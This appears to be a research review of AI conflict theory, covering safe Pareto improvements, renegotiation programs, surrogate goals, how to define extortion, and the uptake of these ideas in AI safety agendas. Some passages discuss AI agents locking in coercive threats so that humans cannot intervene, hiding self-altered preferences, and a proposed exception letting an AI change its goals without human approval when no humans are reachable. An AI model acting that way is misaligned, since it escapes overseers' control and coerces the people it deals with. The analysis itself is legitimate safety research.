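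One assumption is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and that removing these actions does not change how representatives play the rest of the game. This reduces the desert game to the armed options. The other assumption is that, once the dominated actions are gone, representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure (they are isomorphic) if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) turns one game into the other.

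Oesterheld and Conitzer checked that the assumptions are consistent by imagining representatives who each carry a book. The book lists one game of every possible structure and recommends an action for each. A representative removes the dominated actions from its game, finds the game with the same structure in its book and follows the recommendation. Two such representatives satisfy both assumptions, though they may still fight over the desert because their books can recommend incompatible demands.

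Real representatives may not play a game the same way after its actions are renamed. People often coordinate by using names and context, such as a river that makes a natural border, and renaming the actions would remove these cues. Oesterheld and Conitzer also warned that the assumption that dominated actions can be removed becomes implausible if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own. This is awkward for a theory of AI conflict, since advanced AIs might be able to make such commitments.

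Each country also needs protection in case the other sends an army anyway. It can tell its representative to play the modified game only if the other country has given an analogous instruction, and to demand the desert with an army otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that conditional instructions like these can make any SPI the outcome of a program equilibrium, provided that the representatives' default play gives each player at least its minimax payoff. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by backing out alone. The result leaves open why the players would settle on this equilibrium rather than another. Oesterheld has since pointed out that, although an SPI is better for everyone than the default, a player might prefer a third option, such as an aggressive commitment, to both.

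### How hard is it to find one?

Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that deciding whether a game has a nontrivial SPI is NP-complete, even with two players. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A solution here maps the reduced game into the original game so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for every player, and the number of possible mappings grows very fast with the size of the games. The proof shows that a method that always solved this problem quickly could also be used to quickly find a given small network inside a larger one, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

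The result covers only SPIs that follow from the two assumptions alone, in games where the representatives choose among the original actions and the input is a full table of payoffs. It is also a worst-case result. The search time is at most roughly the total number of actions raised to the power of the number left after dominated actions are removed. In the desert game, that is 8 to the power of 4, or 4,096, which is trivial for a computer.

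The difficulty disappears if the players have more freedom. Suppose the representatives choose between mere tokens, and the players agree in advance how to translate each pair of tokens into a real outcome or a lottery over real outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that an efficient algorithm can then decide whether a strict SPI exists, provided the players know which outcomes the representatives might produce. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies the more general problem of deciding, from a list of assumptions about how games correspond, whether one game is a safe improvement on another. With arbitrary assumptions this is also intractable in the worst case, but for most natural assumptions a few simple rules of inference can be used to find every answer efficiently.

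So the hardness result has little bearing on the conflicts that motivated the theory. Two parties on the brink of war know which outcome to replace without running an algorithm, but one or both may not want to join in replacing it.

### The incentive to demand more

The game of 40 and 60 shows why they might not. Suppose the two parties dividing 100 agree to hold a simulated war if both lock in a demand of 60. Each wins half the time and the winner takes everything, so the clash is worth 50 on average to each instead of 0.

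| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

Every cell is at least as good for both parties as before, so this is an SPI if their demands stay the same. But they have no reason to keep their demands the same. Demanding 60 now yields 60 or 50, and demanding 40 yields 40. In the original game, demanding 60 was better only if the chance p that the other party also demanded 60 was below one third, but now it is better whatever p is.

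If both parties respond by demanding 60, each gets 50, which is good for a party that feared a war but disappointing for one that expected the other to give way. In the original game, demanding 60 is worth 60(1 − p), where p is the chance that the other party also demands 60. This is more than 50 whenever p is below one sixth. If A puts p at 10%, it expects 54 in the original game but only 50 under the agreement, because B would no longer have any reason to demand 40. So A refuses to join. If B believes the same about A, it refuses too, and both then demand 60 and fight a real war.

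In the formal version, the countries tell their representatives to treat an unarmed clash as a war. A representative that truly values the simulated war at 0 will still demand 60 only when p is below one third. But a party that knows the clash is worth 50 to it would prefer to choose a representative that demands 60. The word "safe" covers uncertainty about how the representatives will play, but not the possibility that the players will bargain differently because an SPI is available.

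Another approach changes the game but keeps the players' incentives the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken in which player 2 has an extra action, "concede", which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, since swerving is always better. But the players can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and act according to the result. If player 1's slip reads "dare" and player 2's reads "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 of the 8 to player 2 in compensation, leaving them with 5 and 3 instead of the original 5 and 1. With similar rules for the other cases, every payoff is half the original plus 2.5. A crash gives each player −2 instead of −9, but exactly the same gambles are worth taking as before.

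This method fails in the game of 40 and 60. The outcomes 60–40 and 40–60 already divide the whole pie, so no change can improve them for one party without hurting the other. A's payoffs of 60 and 40 must therefore stay the same. A rescaling that keeps two different numbers the same changes nothing, so the payoff of 0 must stay the same too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this argument to prove that a class of two-player games has no such SPI, even if the players can commit to destroying some of their own payoffs.

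Their solution is to bring in an outsider. In the game of 40 and 60, the parties could sell a bettor the right to the whole pie whenever both demand 60, and split the price. They would still get nothing from the pie in that case, so their incentives would not change. In the mixed equilibrium both demand 60 one time in nine, so the right is worth about 11. Each party would then expect about 45.6 instead of 40, and the pie would never be destroyed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that improvements of this kind exist in essentially every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. However, the bettor needs an estimate of p, which the parties could do without, and a way to collect from two parties that came close to war.

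### Would each party choose to take part?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025; first circulated in 2024) examines whether each party would join an SPI voluntarily. In the paper's model, players submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player has beliefs, which may be wrong, about what the other will submit, and picks the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. Both can therefore commit to demanding 60, each confident that the other will yield.

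A "renegotiation program" contains an ordinary program, its default, and first checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it plays the default. If so, it computes the outcome the two defaults would produce. When that outcome is wasteful, as when both demand 60, each program looks up the improvement it is set to accept. If the two improvements match, the programs carry out that improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults.

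DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a player never expects to lose by turning its program into a renegotiation program, provided it believes that nobody punishes renegotiation. This means that if the two programs fail to renegotiate, the other side treats the renegotiation program just as it would have treated the default program inside it. The player then gets what it would have got anyway if the other program does not renegotiate or wants a different improvement, and does at least as well if the improvements match.

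If the two players propose different improvements, they may end up fighting after all. For example, A might propose an even lottery while B proposes one that B wins 55% of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In a variant of their desert game, a second SPI lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both countries demand it. Aliceland prefers this SPI, and Bobbesia prefers the original. They advise players to be accommodating, because in games like this every SPI that can't be safely improved further removes the war, so a player still gains by accepting whichever one the other demands.

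DiGiovanni and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't rely on either side being accommodating. They let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the default, and this set can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an efficient outcome from the overlap.

In the game of 40 and 60, A can add every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A between 40 and 60. None of these gives B more than it would get by yielding, so the offer gives B no reason to hold out. B can likewise add every outcome that gives A exactly 40 and B between 40 and 60. The only outcome in both sets gives each party 40. If A also offered 50 each, B would have a reason to refuse the 60–40 split it might otherwise have accepted.

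The general theorem is that, under the paper's assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. This set of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. Here it is 40 for each party, compared with 0 if they fight. Matthew Rabin had shown in 1991 that players who talk before a game get at least this much if they know each other's strategies. The newer theorem covers players who may be wrong about each other.

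The guarantee's value depends on the game. In the game of 40 and 60, it saves 40 for each party. If the parties could demand any share of the pie, one efficient outcome would give everything to the other side, so each party's guarantee would be 0. The guarantee would then be no better than an ordinary war worth 0 to both, but it would replace a war worth −50 to each with an outcome worth 0. DiGiovanni describes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. It therefore protects more against extreme threats, such as doomsday devices, than against the usual losses from fighting.

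DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that renegotiating repeatedly does not guarantee the players anything more, even if every round must bring some gain. Suppose A believes that in the final round B will probably accept an outcome close to A's favorite, 60–40. A then concedes very little in each round, so B ends up with barely more than 40. If B believes the same about A, both improve in every round but still finish just above 40 each. The players could do better with other beliefs, but renegotiation cannot ensure it.

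### Doubts about the assumptions

The guarantee needs a stronger no-punishment assumption. When a player adds the fallback outcomes to its set, the other side must not respond by accepting less than before. The paper argued that the other side has nothing to gain by doing so.

In the 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni reports a problem that Lukas Finnveden found with this argument. The paper's algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the right type, however aggressively it bargains. In the game of 40 and 60, a B that can count on the fallback gets 40 by demanding 40 and at least 40 by demanding 60, so it may as well demand 60. A then gets 40 in cases where it would have had 60. A could probably fix this by offering the fallback only if B does not bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

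The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but there is now less reason to think real bargainers would meet them. The paper called the assumptions mild. In July 2026 the three researchers toned down their public statements about how plausible the assumptions are, and they now acknowledge that the assumptions are arguably strong.

Another objection still applies after the repair. An agent might avoid looking at the details of the other's program, for fear that doing so would let the other exploit it. It might check only whether the other side uses SPIs and bargain harder against everyone who does. A carefully worded conditional offer would then have no effect on it.

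### Two standards for honest demands

If the availability of an SPI can raise demands, a party will want some assurance before it joins. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards the party might apply and calls both definitions provisional.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI, so the other side loses nothing by taking part. Renegotiation programs satisfy this automatically when the parties submit their programs simultaneously, since neither party's choice can influence the other's.

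Foreknowledge independence means that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. Suppose A expects B to accept simulated wars and therefore builds an AI that demands 60 from everyone. The AI demands 60 whether or not B takes part, so it meets the participation standard. But A would have chosen 40 if it had known that B would refuse, so the AI fails the foreknowledge standard. If B refuses and has also locked in 60, the SPI has caused a real war.

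Some SPI researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, though DiGiovanni says the precise argument for it is less clear. Requiring it would make the order of decisions matter a great deal. An AI that already has a surrogate goal has something to lose when others threaten that goal, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. If its developers fix the demands first and add the surrogate goal afterwards, they choose the demands knowing that the threats would be harmless to them.

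### What the 2026 agenda leaves open

The 2024 theorems assume that the players commit simultaneously, whereas a real AI might announce its commitment first to influence the others. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument does not need simultaneity, but the researchers have not checked this precisely. The theorems also require each program to verify what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose. A surrogate goal might avoid this requirement, because an outsider could simply confirm that the AI has the goal and that its owner has fully delegated the bargaining to it.

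Other questions are about how people might rule out SPIs by accident. Developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the AI would have to keep its original goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The agenda includes a search for more scenarios like this, and possibly a checklist of warning signs for developers.

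CLR also plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, and whether they understand SPIs when given an explanation. So far the evidence is anecdotal, but CLR's researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context.

### Which insights needed a proof

The basic idea did not need a proof. Baumann's post had already described surrogate goals, the need to make them credible and the worry that adopting them might encourage threats. One line of arithmetic shows the incentive problem in the game of 40 and 60, although the problem is easy to miss if one knows only the slogan that an SPI makes everybody better off. Participation independence and foreknowledge independence are easy to understand from an example.

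The proofs added more where intuition gives no clear answer. It is not obvious that repeated renegotiation sometimes guarantees no more than a single round does, or that a party can safely offer its opponent a fallback up to the point of full concession but no further. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that in one game, an SPI of the token kind exists only if a player can commit to burning money, meaning destroying some of its own gains. In that game, improving one outcome for player 1 also improves it for player 2, which would distort player 2's incentives unless player 2 destroyed the extra gain.

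The 2024 proof also required stating what each side must believe about the other. Because the paper specified an algorithm and an assumption, Finnveden could identify the step where the offer stops being harmless. It would have been hard to find a flaw in an informal claim that sensible agents would accept a harmless fallback.

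## When does a demand count as extortion?

A natural rule for an AI that bargains is to refuse threats and accept trades. To follow it, the AI has to tell the two apart, and it can't do that from the wording of a proposal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both propose "your money or your life", and in both cases the listener lives if and only if they pay. But without the proposal, the robber's victim would have kept both the money and the life, while the company's customer would have died.

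Whether a demand counts as extortion depends on what would have happened without the proposal. This reference outcome is called the extortion baseline, and it is hard to decide what it should be.

### Two dams

Suppose A can build a dam that would cost B 50, and asks B to pay 30 in return for not building it. In one version the dam would earn A 10, and in the other it would cost A 10. The table gives A's payoff first.

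| | Profitable dam | Costly dam |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds, B has not paid** | 10, −50 | −10, −50 |
| **B pays, A does not build** | 30, −30 | 30, −30 |
| **No payment, no dam** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If A will carry out its plan, B must choose between losing 30 and losing 50 in both columns. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its next move pays in both cases. Yet the two demands seem very different. A would have built the profitable dam even without making a demand, so the payment leaves both better off than if A had built it. A had no reason to build the costly dam except to collect the 30, so B ends up 30 worse off than if A had never considered building it.

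Hillel Steiner put the distinction into symbols in 1975. Let *a* be how well off the recipient is if they comply, *b* if they refuse, and *n* if nobody had made the proposal. The proposal is a threat when *n* > *a* > *b*, and an offer when *a* > *b* = *n*. For the costly dam, 0 > −30 > −50, so A is threatening B. For the profitable dam, −30 > −50 = −50, so A is making an offer. Stevens objected in *Coercive Offers* (1988) that an offer can be so poor that refusing it is better than accepting. The formula is easy to amend to allow for this, but applying it still requires a value for *n*.

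In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on a forum for AI alignment researchers, Stuart Armstrong added conditions on the party making the demand. The extorter must prefer the victim's surrender to every other outcome, and must lose by carrying out the threat. The victim must prefer the default to surrendering, and must be worse off than under the default if the threat is carried out. This last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining, since a trader who threatens to walk away threatens only to return both sides to where they started. The costly dam meets all of these conditions if the default is "no dam".

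Armstrong stressed that his definition of extortion has nothing to do with niceness. People can extort fair treatment, and many boycotts in the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on which outcome is taken as the default.

### What A would do without B

One possible baseline is what A would do if B did not exist. This classifies the two dams correctly, since without B, A would build only the profitable one. But it fails when A's usual conduct is something A does for B. A landlord would not heat a flat that had no tenant, so under this baseline a landlord's threat to turn off the heating in January counts as an offer to keep it on, not as extortion.

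A better candidate is what A would do if B existed but could not respond. In one of the puzzles Armstrong collected about such cases in *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, a manufacturer agrees to make a car for £100, and the contract omits the color because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The buyer much prefers black. The manufacturer then commits to painting the car green unless the buyer pays £10 more. A commenter called this blackmail, since the manufacturer would have no motive to use green paint if the buyer were a rock.

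Another participant asked what happens if the rock is automated and offers £10 whenever someone threatens it with green paint. This machine deliberates no more than an ordinary rock does, but threatening it is profitable. So "could not respond" has to mean something like "would not pay", and the test then depends on which fixed behavior one imagines for B.

The more serious problem is that the test depends on A's tastes. Commenters on an earlier post, *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, discussed a man who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone. He would blow it up even if you were a rock, so by this test he is offering you a trade. Agents would then have a reason to acquire such tastes. If A altered itself to get 20 points of pleasure from dams, it would gain 10 from building the costly dam, and its extortion would count as a trade. The commenter who had proposed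 the test saw this problem and replied that A would not have altered itself unless it expected others to respond to incentives. That may be right, but B would need to know how A acquired its tastes, which A has good reason to hide.

Some threats that most people accept also count as extortion under this test. A city pays for speed cameras largely because drivers respond to fines. If drivers could not respond, the city would have little reason to pay for the cameras, so the test classifies its fines as extortion.

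### What people normally expect

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) began the modern philosophical debate. Nozick compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". On this test, a proposal is a threat if the branch the recipient likes less is worse than what would normally happen. A robber who demands a passerby's valuables at gunpoint is making a threat, because a passerby who keeps their valuables normally comes to no harm. A salesman who offers a holiday for a price is not, because a customer who doesn't pay normally gets no holiday.

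Nozick saw that "normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what morally ought to happen. In his best-known case, quoted in Kiener's *Coercion*, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason proposes one day not to beat him the next morning if and only if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people see it as a threat.

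If the baseline is what the other side expects, anyone who makes harm routine benefits. If A had built a costly dam every spring for years, B would come to expect it, and the annual payment would count as a trade rather than extortion. An expected baseline can also make harmless conduct count as extortion. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making them a poorer offer.

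In politics, the parties may disagree about what the default is. In Armstrong's example, the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, which the Soviets were recklessly violating. The Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Negotiators also try to change what counts as the default, for instance by saying that they want peace but may be unable to control their army. This presents their demand as a request for help in preventing something that would happen anyway.

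### What A is entitled to do

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline. On his account, someone makes a threat if they propose to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, often by violating the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. As expected, the slave owner is making a threat however often he has beaten the slave, because the slave ought not to be beaten at all.

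Nozick's example of a drug supplier points the other way. In the version given in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, a supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 will now do so only if the addict also performs some disagreeable task. Nobody is morally obliged to sell drugs, so by the moral baseline this is an offer, though it looks like a threat to cut off the addict's supply. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the moral and expected baselines diverge. Both proposals then count as threats, because the slave would rather not be beaten and the addict would rather buy on the old terms.

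Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. But if they always matter, almost any commercial demand counts as a threat. For example, customers would prefer free electricity, and if free electricity is the baseline, a company that disconnects people who don't pay is threatening them.

Some critics reject the moral baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argued that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, so wrongness should not be part of its definition. Zimmerman's baseline is instead what the recipient would face without the proposer's interference. For example, an employer might offer a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. The pittance is better than starving, but on this view it should be compared with being free to leave.

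Another weakness of the moral baseline is that it ignores A's payoff, which is the only difference between the two dam cases. If B has a right to the river's flow, both of A's demands are threats. If A has a right to build, neither is, even though A would build the unprofitable dam to put pressure on B. Kiener describes one attempt to repair this kind of problem, which treats a proposal as illegitimate if it makes an undue connection between a lawful act and a demand, such as threatening to report somebody's crimes unless they enroll in a clinical trial. Applying this test requires a way to decide which connections are undue.

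### The disagreement point

Game theorists have often avoided the question by building a baseline into their definitions. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. When the parties can pay each other freely, the solution splits the total gains equally.

For the profitable dam, the disagreement point is 10 for A and −50 for B, a total of −40. Without the dam the total is 0, so a deal adds 40, which the Nash solution splits equally. A ends with 30 and B with −30, so A's demand for 30 matches the Nash solution.

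The costly dam has two possible disagreement points. If A would leave the river alone, both get 0 without a deal, so a deal saves nothing and B pays nothing. If A would carry out its threat, the disagreement point is −10 for A and −50 for B. A deal then saves 60, each party gains 30, and B pays 20. The same formula therefore gives a fair payment of either 0 or 20 for not building a dam that A doesn't want, depending on which disagreement point the analyst uses.

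Even when the parties agree on a disagreement point, or default, one of them can gain by lying about its preferences. Armstrong (2013) showed in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that under the Nash solution, a party who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any definite outcome that both prefer to the default. It only has to claim that every other outcome is worse for it than the default. Armstrong proved similar results for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and one of his own. In the profitable dam example, A could claim that the dam would earn it 48 instead of 10. The Nash solution would then have B pay 49, and B would think they had split a small gain equally. If both parties lie like this, they usually end up at the default, so here A would build a dam that harms B five times as much as it benefits A.

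A could also claim that the costly dam would earn it 10. Someone who cannot check A's accounts would then be unable to tell extortion from trade.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The most famous use of the word "extortion" in recent game theory also depends on a chosen baseline. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied a repeated game between two players. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson found strategies that let one player, the extortioner, fix the ratio between the players' long-run gains, whatever the opponent does. They measured these gains from a baseline of 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

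With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner wants its own gain over 1 to be three times the opponent's. After each round it computes its own gain minus three times the opponent's, divides the result by 26, and adds this to 1 if it has just cooperated or to 0 if it has just defected. The answer is its probability of cooperating in the next round. (Other divisors also work, provided that they are at least 13.)

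| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | Own gain minus three times opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only the opponent cooperated** | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

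The third column therefore determines how much the extortioner's cooperation rises or falls from one round to the next. Over a long game, cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes must average to zero. The extortioner's average gain is then exactly three times the opponent's.

Suppose the opponent always cooperates. The extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so on average it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 30/11 and 10/11. The opponent can do no better, because any strategy that lowered the extortioner's gain would also lower its own. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 1.

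Whether Press and Dyson's strategy counts as extortion depends on the default. If the default is mutual defection, the opponent gains 10/11 of a point by giving in. Armstrong's condition that the victim must prefer the default then fails, and the extortioner is only driving a hard bargain. If the default is mutual cooperation, the opponent gets over a point less than the 3 it would have had, and the threat is to push it down to 1. Press and Dyson's formula uses mutual defection as the baseline, although the word "extortion" fits the mutual cooperation baseline. They observed that against an opponent who understands what is going on, the game becomes an Ultimatum Game in which the extortioner proposes the split.

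Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might relent. Press and Dyson imagined one who sets a strategy and then leaves, so that resistance cannot change it. But Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that extortion strategies do poorly in large, evolving populations, where more generous strategies replace them.

### Designing an agent that refuses threats

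An AI's designers would have it refuse threats mainly to discourage people from making them, so they can choose among the baselines by checking whether refusal would discourage the demand. Suppose B refuses A's demand with probability *r*, and A always builds when B refuses. With the costly dam, A expects 30(1 − *r*) − 10*r* from making the demand, which is negative if B refuses more than three quarters of the time. If A knows this, it has no reason to make the demand. With the profitable dam, A gets at least 10 however often B refuses, so refusing doesn't deter A, and B loses 50 by refusing instead of 30 by accepting.

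B's best policy therefore depends on what A would do if it expected no payment, even where that conflicts with ordinary moral judgment. In one case from the blackmail thread, a Baron has a Countess's letters and offers to sell them to her for $50,000, although a tabloid has offered him $100,000. A Baronet has other letters that he would have to pay to publish. The commenter who described the case thought that both men were blackmailers in the ordinary sense, but that it makes sense for the Countess to commit to refusing only the Baronet.

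If B can't tell whether a dam would be profitable for A, it will sometimes respond wrongly to A's demand. If B always refuses and A knows it, B loses 50 to every profitable dam and nothing to unprofitable ones, because A won't build them. If B always pays, it loses 30 each time. Always refusing is better only if more than 40% of the builders B might face have unprofitable dams. But that proportion won't stay fixed, since a reputation for paying attracts people who would never otherwise have considered building.

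These calculations assume that A learns B's policy before making its threat. If A has already committed to its threat, B loses 50 by refusing, and the parties are back in a commitment race. The calculations also assume that both sides use the same baseline. When firefighters strike, the union and city hall can each accuse the other of endangering the public. Two AIs that refuse all extortion but measure it from different baselines could fight in the same way as Kokotajlo's two agents with different ideas of fairness.

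Armstrong concluded that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations once they know what it is. That is plausible for partners who deal with each other repeatedly under common rules. It helps strangers less, because they would have to agree on the default before bargaining, and each has a reason to prefer a different one. Surrogate goals are appealing partly because they could make a carried-out threat less harmful without an agreement on what is fair.

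### What the theorems leave open

None of the theorems discussed so far determines the baseline. Tennenholtz's theorem on program equilibrium comes closest to distinguishing the two dams. It shows that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff the other can hold them to. A can hold B to −50 in both cases, so a payment of 30 is sustainable for both dams. B can hold A to 10 if the dam is profitable, but to 0 if it is costly, so "no payment, no dam" is sustainable only for the costly dam. The theorem therefore shows that B could avoid paying an extorter, but not that it will.

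The post on unpacking blackmail took a skeptical view of the concept. Once somebody has made a demand, the default outcome can no longer happen, since the default is what would have happened without the demand. The remaining payoffs do not show whether the demand was a threat or an offer. The post suggested that "blackmail" might just be people's name for their feeling that they shouldn't cooperate, which they reach by reasoning they are not aware of. If so, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" leaves the hardest part of the decision to intuition, and a programmer who writes it into an AI has not yet specified what the AI should do.

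According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines are useful, depending on what is at issue in a claim of coercion. A court deciding whether to enforce a contract may care about rights, while an agent trying to discourage threats needs to know what the other side would do if it expected to get nothing. A designer who chooses the second baseline should expect some unwelcome results, since the agent will pay both the Baron with the tabloid offer and the man who enjoys blowing up cars.

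## Which concepts and which results have been taken up?

Documents that set priorities for AI safety research are a good place to look for the theory's influence, because their writers have limited space and many ideas to choose from. A term may appear in a single sentence, organize a whole section, or change what somebody does, for example by shaping a grant or a rule. "Credible commitment" organizes whole sections. The terms that AI conflict theorists coined rarely appear, and several of those theorists helped write one of the few documents that use them. Apart from grants that pay for the theory itself, the clearest link to a budget is a 2026 funding call, and that link is partial.

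### Six terms in four documents

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed cooperation as a field of AI research. They worked at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo, outside the groups at MIRI and CLR that developed AI conflict theory. They date their first draft to August 2019, a few months before Clifton's agenda appeared.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report, which has 44 authors. Clifton was one of its organizers, Oesterheld was a major contributor, and Conitzer and Dennis were advisors. These theorists were well placed to get their ideas into the text, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

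UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is an outsider whose grant program, the Alignment Project, has a research agenda on economic theory and game theory.

Casper and Mindermann (2026) were lead writers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Stuart Russell, who wrote the paper on open-source game theory with Critch and Dennis, sat on the steering committee, but otherwise this document too comes largely from outsiders.

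The table covers the parts of each document that deal with commitment, conflict and interaction between agents.

| Term | Dafoe and colleagues | Hammond and colleagues | UK AISI | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credible commitment** | Organizes a section | Organizes a section | Part of one of four problem areas | Absent, though they discuss verifying commitments across borders |
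| **Commitment race** | Absent | One mention, citing Kokotajlo | Absent | Absent |
| **Safe Pareto improvement** | Absent | Result present, term absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Surrogate goal** | Absent | Idea present, term absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Extortion** | Absent, but "coercion" has its own section | Heads two passages, with no baseline | Absent | Absent |
| **Program equilibrium** | Absent | Tennenholtz's paper present, term absent | Tennenholtz's paper present, term absent | Absent |

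The details of each document matter more than a count of terms. A count can miss writers who use an idea without its label, and it can overstate influence because "credible commitment" was common in economics and political science long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Commitment without the theorists

Dafoe and colleagues list four things that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They draw their case for commitment from social science, citing Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell for the view that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of problems with information or commitment.

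Their main illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Better communication would not help the players, who already know everything about the game, but a commitment by one to cooperate if and only if the other does would help. This is the idea behind program equilibrium, though they present it without code-reading programs or Tennenholtz's theorem.

Dafoe and colleagues also sort commitments by whether they need one party's consent or several parties', and by whether they are unconditional or depend on what others do. A large shop that signs up early for a new development makes an unconditional commitment alone, and its decision changes what smaller tenants expect. Legal contracts need the consent of everyone they bind. Dafoe and colleagues think conditional commitments by a single party are the hardest to construct, probably because they bind that party to a more complex pattern of behavior.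 They expect trusted hardware and contracts written in code to make such commitments easier.

The concept therefore organizes their argument, but little of the credit belongs to AI conflict theory, because the same section could have been written from Fearon and the economics of contracts.

Dafoe and colleagues recognize that an agent able to make credible promises can also make credible threats, but they conjecture that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, just as two chess players who both train tend to gain little advantage over each other.

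A commitment race is a counterexample, because giving both sides the same new ability can make both worse off. In the game of 40 and 60, suppose that two parties who cannot lock in their demands would split the pie evenly and get 50 each. If only one can lock in a demand, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both can, they may both lock in 60 and get nothing, and in the mixed equilibrium each has an expected payoff of 40.

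Dafoe and colleagues consider their argument strongest for coercion that merely moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, pointing out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive toward one another. That reply assumes leaders can see what the other side has committed to and adjust, but parties in a commitment race may avoid doing so. Kokotajlo's post, already public when they finished the paper in December 2020, would have given them a reason to treat binding commitments separately from other coercive skills.

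### A concept and a missing application, side by side

Hammond and colleagues classify "commitment and trust" as one of seven risk factors. They call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" and illustrate the danger with ransomware. Victims are more willing to pay if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring their data, so this ability makes the extortion more profitable.

Hammond and colleagues describe a pressure to remove people from decisions. A threat made through an AI agent may be credible only if no human can step in and call it off, so anyone who wants to make such threats has a reason to hand over control completely. They add, citing Kokotajlo, that this could become worse if other parties make incompatible commitments, leading to a "commitment race".

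This is the only use of the term in their discussion of commitment, and they do not explain why parties would want to commit before learning about one another. The sentence still contributes to the argument by recasting one reckless actor's mistake as a problem between several actors, though the idea does not organize the discussion.

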